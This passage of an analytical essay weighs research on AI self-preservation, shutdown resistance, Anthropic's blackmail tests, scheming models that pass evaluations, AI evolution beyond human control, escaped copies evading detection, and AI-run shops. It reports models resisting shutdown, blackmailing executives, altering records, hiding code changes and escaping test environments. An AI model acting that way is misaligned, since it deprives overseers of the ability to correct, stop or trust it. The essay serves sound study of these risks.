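| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

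Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution about impostors. Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of the requests to stop that it could not verify, but none of those it could verify, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. A test in which requests cannot be verified will give a cautious model a bad score.

Caution does not explain all the failures. In the recordings of real developers, 61 per cent came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. The most common reason the models gave in those recordings, in about a quarter of failures, was that the task came first. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. A wish to go on existing was not among the main categories of stated reasons, although 8 to 17 per cent of failures fell under "other" and many included no reason.

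Biyani and colleagues point out two large gaps in the experiment. A model that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would count as fully compliant. The test also included only goals given in the instructions, so it provides little evidence about goals a model might have acquired in training.

### Threats of replacement

The results of Anthropic's 2025 tests are harder to explain by unfinished work. In the best-known test, a model working for a fictional company learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude, tried to blackmail him.

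One condition in Anthropic's experiment, quoted in a reader's comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, fits their explanation least well. Anthropic removed the explicit goal and any conflict with the company, and told each model that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so their shutdown must be bad for it. Others doubted the description of the new model, and a few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected the cause was a combination of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explicit safety warnings did not stop the behaviour either.

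The scenario did contain strong hints. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* describes an informal test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line in the model's instructions about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. The secret affair and the deadline also made blackmail an obvious next step in the story. But The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real than when they thought it was a test, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were only playing along.

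In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later said the behaviour originally came from imitating internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It said the later stages of training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Its best remedy was to teach the model why such actions were wrong, since examples of good behaviour were not enough. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but its simulations of other workplaces have revealed new failures, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

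Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a milder bias. They showed 23 models the test scores of an old system and a slightly better new one, and asked whether to upgrade. Each model answered twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. They counted a model as biased in a scenario if it favoured its own side both times. Thirteen of the 23 did this in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5 per cent. A model that answered at random would favour its own side both times in 25 per cent of scenarios and the other side both times in another 25 per cent, but Migliarini and colleagues found the second pattern extremely rare.

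Favouring whichever role it has just been given looks more like advocacy than self-preservation on the model's part. A lawyer who argued first for a tenant and then for a landlord would get the maximum bias score. A model given the role of the new system also has no existing operation to preserve. The finding still matters for anyone who wants an AI system's advice on whether to replace it.

### Scarcity and poison in a simulated world

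In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a situation closer to an animal's. Their simulation is based on Sugarscape, a classic computer simulation in which agents compete for food. Each agent moves around a grid, uses energy at every step, and dies when it runs out. It can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent to take what it has. Each agent receives these rules but no instruction to survive.

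In one experiment by Masumori and Ikegami, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. GPT-4o's drop would then be from five attacks to one.

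In another experiment, the agent had to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When there was poison on the path, compliance fell to 33 per cent for four models, including GPT-4o, while three others still always complied.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as survival instincts that the models absorbed from human writing. But the poison experiment has a simpler explanation, because even an agent that sought only the treasure would have had a reason to hesitate. The instructions stated that an agent would die soon after stepping on the poison, and a dead agent cannot collect treasure. Even the models that always complied advanced only about seven steps, roughly half as far as on the safe path. The effect of the word "game" fits imitation at least as well as instinct, because the word changes the kind of story the model is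 continuing without changing the danger.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A model that resists shutdown may be imitating people or fictional machines. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for something that resisting shutdown helps it do, such as finishing tasks regardless of obstacles. It may have reasoned that it needs to keep running to achieve its current goal. The behaviour may also be an artefact of unclear instructions or heavy hints in the test. Several of these explanations can apply to the same model.

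High scores in training do not reveal which motive produced them. This is the starting point of the behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed to predict what AI systems will want. They ask which patterns of thought would cause actions that lead training to keep those same patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to their original post, describes three kinds of answer:

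- Fitness-seekers want a high reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence after training as a means to some long-term goal of their own.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as flattering the user.

All three may behave identically in training, in which case the update formula multiplies them by the same factor and no amount of training changes the odds between them. They can still behave very differently once the model is in use. A kludge that formed around finishing tasks would resist shutdown in the middle of a job and accept it afterwards. A schemer would accept shutdown in any test it recognised and resist when it expected to succeed.

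Experimenters could separate the effects of imitation and reward by giving a model the same test after each stage of training. In the formula, imitation sets the starting probability of resistance to shutdown, and reward sets its growth. Resistance that was already common after text prediction would point to imitation, while a rise during reinforcement learning would point to reward. Anthropic's statement about Claude supports imitation. But according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. They used questionnaires, and a model's answers about shutdown may not match its behavior. A stronger test would compare two models trained identically except that one had never seen stories about machines that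 resist being switched off.

If models reason from a goal, their behaviour can be predicted more exactly. Like the sliding-block machine, they should resist less when their work is done or when a capable successor will take over. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's models always complied after finishing their maths, as the first prediction implies. But in Anthropic's test, contrary to the second, most models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement shared their priorities, although some of them doubted that it did.

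In Migliarini and colleagues' test, the bias of one small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 86 to 42 per cent when the model could reason before answering. This suggests that the bias was closer to a reflex than to a strategy, because a conclusion that comes from reasoning should get stronger with more time to reason.

An artefact should disappear when experimenters change the wording or make the situation more natural. The Palisade result largely did, because clearer instructions removed nearly all the resistance to shutdown. Biyani and colleagues' recordings of real developers are better evidence of a real tendency, though a small one. Two other language models judged how likely each transcript was to be a test. On average, they gave these recordings 0.79, even after the shutdown request, and genuine transcripts 0.81, so they could hardly tell them apart.

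A scheming model would behave well in all of these experiments, so none of them would reliably expose it. Low rates of resistance are therefore stronger evidence against reflexes and kludges than against a model that can detect when it is being watched. Evidence about scheming would have to come from inside the network, or from situations that gave the model no sign that it was being tested.

Selection in training may also explain only part of a model's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the approach leaves out the effects of reflection, which might matter most. It compares AI systems with people, many of whose motives come from culture rather than directly from natural selection. If models gain lasting memories and exchange more messages with one another, their motives could keep changing after training.

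## Tame foxes and commercial AI models

Training adjusts a single model, but companies also choose between models, developing some further and dropping others. Breeders choose between animals in much the same way. They cannot design a fox, and often don't know why one fox differs from another, but they can decide which foxes breed. Selection by people therefore lies between natural selection and free design.

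### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known breeding experiment, in Siberia, to find out whether selecting silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone could turn them into something like dogs. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described the method in *American Scientist* in 1999. Once a month, an experimenter offered each cub food while trying to stroke it. The foxes graded least tame fled or bit. The tamest, which Trut called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked people's hands.

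The staff usually bred no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They did not train the foxes, and they limited the animals' contact with people so that differences in behaviour would come mainly from genes. By the tenth generation 18 per cent of the cubs were elite, and by the twentieth 35 per cent. By the late 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations, the figure was between 70 and 80 per cent.

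Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had produced these features too. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and three colleagues objected that the experiment had not started with wild animals. The founding foxes descended from foxes on Canadian fur farms, where people had bred them since the nineteenth century, and some of those foxes already had spotted coats and were friendly.

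The objection seriously weakens the claims that tameness brought the other features with it and that a few decades are enough to domesticate a wild animal. It weakens the main result less, because the share of elite foxes in Siberia kept rising while the staff chose the parents. Earlier breeding may have supplied some of the variation the staff worked with.

The staff controlled the foxes by caging them and choosing their mates, not by making them tame. The same institute later bred a second line for aggression towards people, and the staff caged those foxes too and chose their mates just as strictly.

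### Hendrycks's argument

Breeding can produce a docile animal because the breeder wants one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, doubts that the companies developing AI will have that much control over the result. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI models vary, because companies build them differently and users give them different goals and restrictions.
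2. Some spread more widely than others, because people copy the ones that work best.
3. New models inherit features from successful old ones, so all three of Lewontin's conditions hold.
4. Companies and armed forces compete, and those that insist on slow or cautious AI lose ground. Safety measures therefore weaken, and selection has more influence on which models survive.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives, and he argues that these will not hold between advanced AI and people.
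6. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies copy it. After an agent has worked well for a year, its owners stop checking its output and give it broader tasks, perhaps with access to bank accounts.

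Hendrycks contrasts this with a scenario in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and dominates the market, so that its researchers' intentions shape nearly all such systems. He considers this scenario highly improbable. His pessimism depends on competition among many developers, just as the fights between Kershenbaum's robots depended on the absence of a singleton. He also thinks AI would evolve quickly, since its generations could take minutes rather than decades.

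### Who controls reproduction

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary in temperament, pups inherit some of the variation, and people often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding. This has made many breeds meek and obedient, which is close to the opposite of selfish.

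Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his prediction of selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. He set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology, a view Godfrey-Smith shares. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is decisive for predicting whether AI will be selfish.

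The criticism is sound for steps 1 to 3, but it does not refute step 4, because Hendrycks also argues that competition will take the choice away from careful developers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will keep control of which AI systems reproduce, and what they will select for while they have that control.

Boudry and Friederich treat human control over reproduction as the mark of domestication. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates, and an animal whose descendants breed without human control has gone feral. They consider current AI systems fully domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models.

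Some biologists define domestication differently. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control. National Geographic mentions feral hogs as domestic animals that nobody controls. The dispute is largely about a word. Whatever we call feral hogs, people no longer decide which ones breed, so selection can favour traits that no farmer would want.

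Domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense does not guarantee safety. They point out that people have bred some fighting dogs for viciousness, and that an army could select AI systems for lethality while completely controlling their reproduction. The Siberian foxes bred for aggression were also domesticated in this sense.

### Models that hide their aims

A fox cannot work out why the experimenter is offering it food, but a capable AI model may understand what its developers are testing for. If it already has selfish aims, it could hide them until after its release. Boudry and Friederich accept this but reply that a model must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it, so such deception does not explain how selection would make models selfish in the first place.

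Selecting against visible selfishness does not remove the hidden kind, but it hardly makes it more common. Suppose a company has 1,000 variants of a model, of which ten are openly selfish, ten are selfish but hide it, and 980 have no selfish aims. The company tests them all and removes the ten that are openly selfish. The hidden ones then make up 10 of the remaining 990, so their share rises only from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent.

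The share would grow if the hidden aims also raised a model's test scores, for example by making it try harder. A model could also pick up selfish aims from the text it learned from, without any selection between models. Boudry and Friederich do not deny that deceptive AI might cause a catastrophe, but they say it would be Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

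Under Lewontin's conditions, a process either is natural selection or isn't, but Godfrey-Smith later proposed treating this as a matter of degree. His book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) compares evolving populations along several dimensions. One is how closely offspring resemble their parents. Another is whether small changes in an organism bring small changes in its reproductive success, which lets selection make gradual improvements. A third is how far that success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck or circumstances.

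Populations that score high on all these dimensions are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Boudry and Friederich also list several marginal cases. An empire may grow at the expense of its rivals, but it has no clear offspring. Most computer viruses reproduce without mutating, so they have almost no variation for selection to act on.

Commercial AI models are a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. In a paradigm case, individuals inherit only from their parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from competitors and may apply them to all their models at once. A good idea can spread even if the model that first used it has no successors. Engineers also make large changes and sometimes replace a design completely, while selection on animals mostly works through small changes. A model can also spread because its owner has installed it on millions of phones, largely regardless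 of the model's own characteristics.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is whether intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can direct the variation by predicting what a change will do, and the selection by choosing which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing the selection matters more. Even if every change in a model were random, engineers who kept only the obedient variants would get obedient models.

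AI development could also move towards the paradigm case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, selection might well make them selfish and dangerous. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen in that case, but they don't agree that commercial competition already works this way.

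They add that an AI system outside human control need not evolve blindly. If it understood its own design, it might plan its successors, as Kershenbaum's robots do. Selection could still occur between lineages, as it does between the musical and unmusical robots.

### What a market selects

Companies need customers, which limits their choice of models. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a market meets Lewontin's conditions fairly well. Products vary, most descend from earlier products, and some sell better and have more successors. It is mainly consumers who do the selecting, and they know what they want. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that a system that failed to do what we want would "soon die out".

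Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a definite goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Customers often select AI models in the second way. Each picks the most useful model, and nobody decides what the models should be like after ten rounds of these choices.

Customers also select only on what they notice and care about. Passengers who fear a crash will avoid an airline with a bad safety record, so competition between airlines can favour safety. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that fierce competition need not produce the traits that blind selection does. But a customer has less reason to avoid an AI agent that harms other people while serving the customer well.

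Hendrycks's two agents, one that takes illegal shortcuts and one that obeys the law, illustrate the gap. Suppose a shortcut earns a company $10,000, and the authorities catch one shortcut in ten and impose a fine of $50,000. The average fine per shortcut is $5,000, so the agent that takes shortcuts earns $5,000 more on each than the one that obeys the law. If the fine is $150,000, the average is $15,000 and the agent loses $5,000 on each shortcut. The companies are equally competitive in both cases, but the market rewards lawbreaking only when the fine is $50,000.

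Competition can therefore favour either kind of agent, depending on whether courts, regulators and customers can detect harm and penalise those responsible. An agent that hides its actions well makes detection less likely. If the authorities caught only one shortcut in twenty, the larger fine would average $7,500 per shortcut, and breaking the law would be profitable again.

### Breeders and ecosystems

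In April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may emerge soon.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry notes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this resembles his and Friederich's distinction between domestication and blind evolution. Müller and colleagues expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, since these appear even in very simple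 systems, as with the parasites in Tierra.

An evolving AI system need not be very intelligent to do harm. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the rabies virus as an example in its statement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving physical robots could do significant harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if many of them cooperated, as ants and wasps do.

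Evolving AI could also change faster than animals, because a model's successors can inherit the results of its training. A language model might also predict which functions it needed to survive and then find code that provided them, which could speed up either scenario. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this shortcut to the way bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages.

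According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues answer the comparison with domestication partly by pointing to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Thousands of people retrain these models, combine them and publish the results, and no single developer can withdraw a version that turns out badly. People still choose among the models, so the process is closer to Darwin's unconscious selection than to programs evolving without human control. But it is less orderly than the Siberian fox farm, where one institute kept all the animals and chose every breeding pair.

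### Selection for escape

Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help to evade it. This is how bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and insects evolve resistance to pesticides.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI program are running, and each makes 50 new copies before it stops. Operators find and delete 99 per cent of the new copies, so each program leaves half a surviving copy on average and the population halves every generation. But one of the million programs belongs to a variant that is harder to detect. The operators find only 90 per cent of its copies, so it leaves five surviving copies on average.

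After six generations, the ordinary programs have fallen from 1,000,000 to 15,625, and the variant has grown from one program to 15,625. The next generation has about 7,800 ordinary programs and 78,000 copies of the variant. The operators removed nearly all of the variant's competition, although they did not create the variant.

Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised, absolute and complete. The calculation supports a slightly weaker requirement. If the operators could find more than 98 per cent of copies of every variant, each program would leave fewer than one survivor on average and every line would die out. Smallpox disappeared although vaccination never reached everyone, because each case eventually led to fewer than one new case on average. But smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, as Boudry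 observes, so such success is rare.

The calculation also assumes that escaped copies can reproduce and that some differ in ways their descendants inherit. If every copy were identical, the operators' methods would work equally well on all of them, and there would be no better-hidden variant to select.

### Selecting for intelligence

Selection for escape applies when AI systems are already reproducing without permission, but Müller and colleagues also warn about models that are still under control. Farmers have bred cattle for milk and meat for thousands of years, and the animals have become easier to manage. Producing more milk does not help a cow escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a model deceive people or escape from them. If so, developers could lose control of their models by successfully breeding them for that ability.

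Animal breeders have a formula for side effects of this kind, which they call the correlated response. It gives the change in one trait when the breeder selects only for another. If a company selects for capability, the expected change in controllability in one generation is

*i* · *h*₁ · *h*₂ · *r* · *σ*

The symbols mean the following:

- *i* is the intensity of selection, or how far the average capability of the chosen parents exceeds that of the whole population, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread).
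- *h*₁ is the square root of the heritability of capability, which is the share of the variation in capability that comes from inherited differences.
- *h*₂ is the square root of the heritability of controllability.
- *r* is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits. It runs from −1, where whatever raises one lowers the other, to 1, where the two rise together.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of controllability.

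If breeders keep the best fifth of a large population, as Trut's staff did with the female foxes, *i* is about 1.4. Let both *h*₁ and *h*₂ be 0.7, so that inherited differences account for about half of the variation in each trait. Let *r* be −0.3 and *σ* be 1. The change is then

1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.3) × 1 = −0.21

Controllability falls by about 0.2 standard deviations a generation, though nobody selects against it. Capability rises by 1.4 × 0.7², or about 0.7 standard deviations, so the company sees clear progress. If nothing else changed, the average model after ten generations would be about two standard deviations less controllable than the original average. Only about 2 per cent of the original models were that hard to control.

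Whether Müller and colleagues are right about this step depends on the sign of *r*, which nobody has measured for AI models. If *r* were 0.3, the same selection would make models easier to control by the same amount. If it were zero, as it may be for milk and gate-opening, selection for capability would not change how controllable models are.

There are reasons to expect either a positive or a negative *r*. A more capable model is better at understanding what its operators want, including an instruction to stop. It is also better at finding security flaws and at noticing when it is being tested. Controllability may therefore need to be split into two traits, how readily a model obeys and how hard it is for a disobedient model to escape. *r* could be positive for the first and negative for the second. The second trait didn't matter in Siberia because the foxes stayed in their cages however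 clever they were.

To estimate *r*, a company could produce many variants of one model, measure both traits in each, and see how the traits changed together in the variants' successors. Comparing leading models from different companies is not enough, because those models differ in safety training as well as capability.

A negative *r* does not make loss of control inevitable, because a company can also select for controllability directly. With the figures above, rejecting the least controllable quarter of models in each generation would roughly cancel the decline and reduce the gain in capability by only about a tenth. The company could improve controllability further by retraining the remaining models, an option fox breeders lack because they cannot change a fox's genes.

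The remedy depends on how accurately the company measures controllability. Suppose the inherited part of a model's test score has a correlation of only 0.5 with the inherited part of its real controllability, because some models behave well only when they recognise a test. The company would then have to reject about half the models, rather than a quarter, to cancel the same decline. If the correlation were zero, rejecting models based on their test scores would not help, however many it rejected.

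The formula comes from populations with many small inherited differences, such as herds of cattle, and a company that releases a few large models a year has no comparable population. Here the formula is most useful for showing which quantity the two sides disagree about.

### Boudry's commentary and the reply

Boudry answered in PNAS with a short commentary, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their warning in July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry responded with *What Does AI Want?* on his own site.

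Müller and colleagues say that rare catastrophic failures in complex AI are hard to detect because people can judge it only by its behaviour, as breeders judge an animal by its visible traits. Boudry replies that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dog that attacks its owner affects one household, while a company may run the same AI model in a billion conversations, where even a rare failure could happen many times.

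If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Over a billion conversations, the model would do something catastrophic about a thousand times. Müller and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument in this exchange, although the danger comes from copying one model very widely and would exist even if AI never evolved.

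They also disagree about deception. Boudry describes a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving them, but the genes behind the pattern spread because the deception works. He argues that a deceptive language model has nothing similar at stake, because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He calls its behaviour an appearance of deception that comes from the training data, but accepts that even the appearance can be worrying.

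Boudry goes too far in saying that a model's propagation never depends on its deceptions. A company decides which models to develop partly from test results and customer satisfaction, and a model that hides its mistakes may do better on both. Selection could then favour concealment even if the model has no wish to survive. The company is still acting as a breeder, but it is rewarding the wrong trait, as did the researchers whose simulated creatures grew tall and fell over instead of running.

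As evidence that the threat is near, Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. A reader of Boudry's post raised a similar objection, saying that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

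These events count against Boudry's description of today's AI as totally domesticated, if that means people always control what it does. They are weaker evidence of feral evolution, which would also require copies that persisted, varied and passed on their differences. Whether an escaped AI system could support itself long enough for this to happen is a separate question.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, according to which a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle ignores the harm that precautions can do. He gives the example of countries that suspended a Covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, although Covid itself caused far more clots.

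The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, and the case for that ban holds whether feral AI is two years away or fifty. The ban would probably do little harm, since few customers need a product that copies itself without permission. The principle matters more for broader restrictions, such as central control over who may publish or retrain a model, because these would take useful tools away from many people.

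### When breeding becomes an ecosystem

A regulator who wanted to keep AI in the breeder scenario would need to know when a system was leaving it. In a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction will be hard to enforce until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose that developers assess five properties of the whole system, including the tools around the model:

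- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether changes to its instructions, memory, code or parameters persist in later versions
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code or merging with other models
- whether anything selects between the variants, such as test scores, sales or success in evading controls
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers

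They would also require developers of high-impact systems to record each system's ancestry, much as dog breeders keep pedigrees. A record would list the instructions, memories and merged models each version came from, so that investigators who found a dangerous trait in one agent could trace its relatives. Rana and Singh add fixed rules, including a ban on agents renting computers without human approval and a requirement to test whether agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

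The Darwin Gödel Machine shows both the use and the limits of the five questions. It had the first four properties but lacked the fifth, because its agents worked in isolation. Its makers could also stop it at any time, which none of the five questions covers directly. An assessment that counted only the parts of an evolutionary process would judge a well-run breeding programme almost as severely as one that had escaped human control.

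Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but mostly offer yes-or-no rules. Epidemiologists track the average number of people each patient infects, and a regulator could similarly estimate how many surviving copies each unauthorised copy would leave. If that number is below one, an escaped line dies out unless a better variant appears, and if it is above one, the line grows, however simple the program is. The number depends on how well operators detect the copies and how easily each copy can find a computer to run on and someone to pay for it.

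## AI agents that must obtain their own power, computers and money

An animal has to find its own food, which gives it both energy and the material to repair its body. AI models don't obtain their own power or hardware. Their makers, or their makers' customers, pay for everything they need, and a model runs only as long as someone thinks it is worth the money. Farmed cows also depend on people for food, but they can graze on wild grass as well.

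### What keeps a model running

A model that runs in a data centre needs at least six things:

| Need | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|
| Electricity | A power company, with the data centre's own generators as a backup |
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia and the factories that make their designs |
| Cooling | The data centre's operator, often using local water |
| Repair | Technicians who replace failed parts |
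| Network access | Telecommunications companies |
| Payment | The developer, its investors and its customers |

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet at a single price that covers the chips, power, cooling and repair. An AI agent with money and an account could therefore obtain all of these without knowing anything about them. It would still depend on people, but it could change suppliers, whereas a model whose owner stops paying has nobody else to pay for it.

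An AI agent can run for a day with only a working computer and no payment due that day. To copy itself, it also needs access to its own parameters, a second computer with enough memory, and a way to pay for that computer or break into it.

An AI agent with an income could pay people to replace its worn-out hardware and maintain its power supply, so it might support itself financially for decades while still depending on them. Replacing the hardware without people is far harder. It would take robots to fit new parts, factories to make the parts, and mines and power stations to supply the factories, all without human staff. If 10 per cent of an agent's computers failed each year and none were replaced, 35 per cent would be left after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. The electricity would probably fail long before that, because power stations need maintenance too.

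### Surroundings built for the machine

Organisms have to cope with surroundings they did not choose, but many also alter them. Beavers, for example, dam streams and live in the ponds that form. Biologists call this niche construction. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) counts human tools and buildings as niche construction, since they change the conditions in which later generations live and reproduce.

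A data centre is also a constructed niche, but people construct it for the machines. They filter the air, hold the temperature steady, install backup power and keep intruders out. A model running there doesn't need to keep warm, heal wounds or watch for predators, so its developers can devote its whole capacity to the tasks they want done.

The same arrangement makes the model helpless outside its data centre. Beavers can mend a broken dam or move to another stream, but if a data centre's cooling fails, the servers may overheat and shut down within minutes, and a language model cannot replace a pump. Any machine of that size would face the physical and engineering limits of data centres, but the model is helpless because its maintenance is left to people. Builders can make it less so by running copies at several sites, which protects against a local power cut but not against an owner who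 stops paying, because every copy depends on the same account.

### AI shopkeepers

In the best-known trials of whether a model can earn money, the model runs a small shop. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of selling goods from a fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the model passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15, and that it sold metal cubes at a loss. When an employee pointed out that almost all the customers were staff and so qualified for the staff discount, the model said it would end discounts, but it brought them back within days.

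Newer versions of Claude did better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks became rare. The most useful changes included making the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite this agent.

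Even the improved shop was far from supporting itself. People approved its purchases, stocked its shelves and rescued it from bad decisions. The two agents nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, but an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Anthropic's accounts also leave out the cost of running Claude, so the shop's true profits were lower than reported.

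A larger trial by Andon Labs shows that cost. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that also runs on Claude. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a company credit card. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, the AI had cost about the same amount, and just over $60,000 of the budget remained. A reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found revenue "lagging far behind" the cost of the AI, so the shop may have done worse than those figures suggest.

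The budget probably understates the losses. The shop can have spent at most about $60,000, which is the $40,000 missing from its budget plus everything it earned. Five months' rent and the AI bill total $57,500. That would leave about $2,500 for stock and the wages of two full-time workers, whom Luna hired and Andon Labs formally employs (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs is therefore almost certainly paying some of these bills separately.

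Cheaper AI alone would not make the shop profitable, because its revenue works out at about $130 a day and its rent alone is about $250. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, gives Luna's own estimate that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even.

Andon Labs also has an AI agent running a café in Stockholm, with similar results. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the agent costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

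None of these trials shows an agent covering its own costs. But many shops run by people also fail, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager for comparison. Shops may also be an unusually hard test for an AI agent, since an agent selling programming or translation online would need no lease, shelves or clerks. It is also unclear how much of the work the agents do, as one of Luna's clerks, quoted by Slashdot, said, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

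### Copying without help

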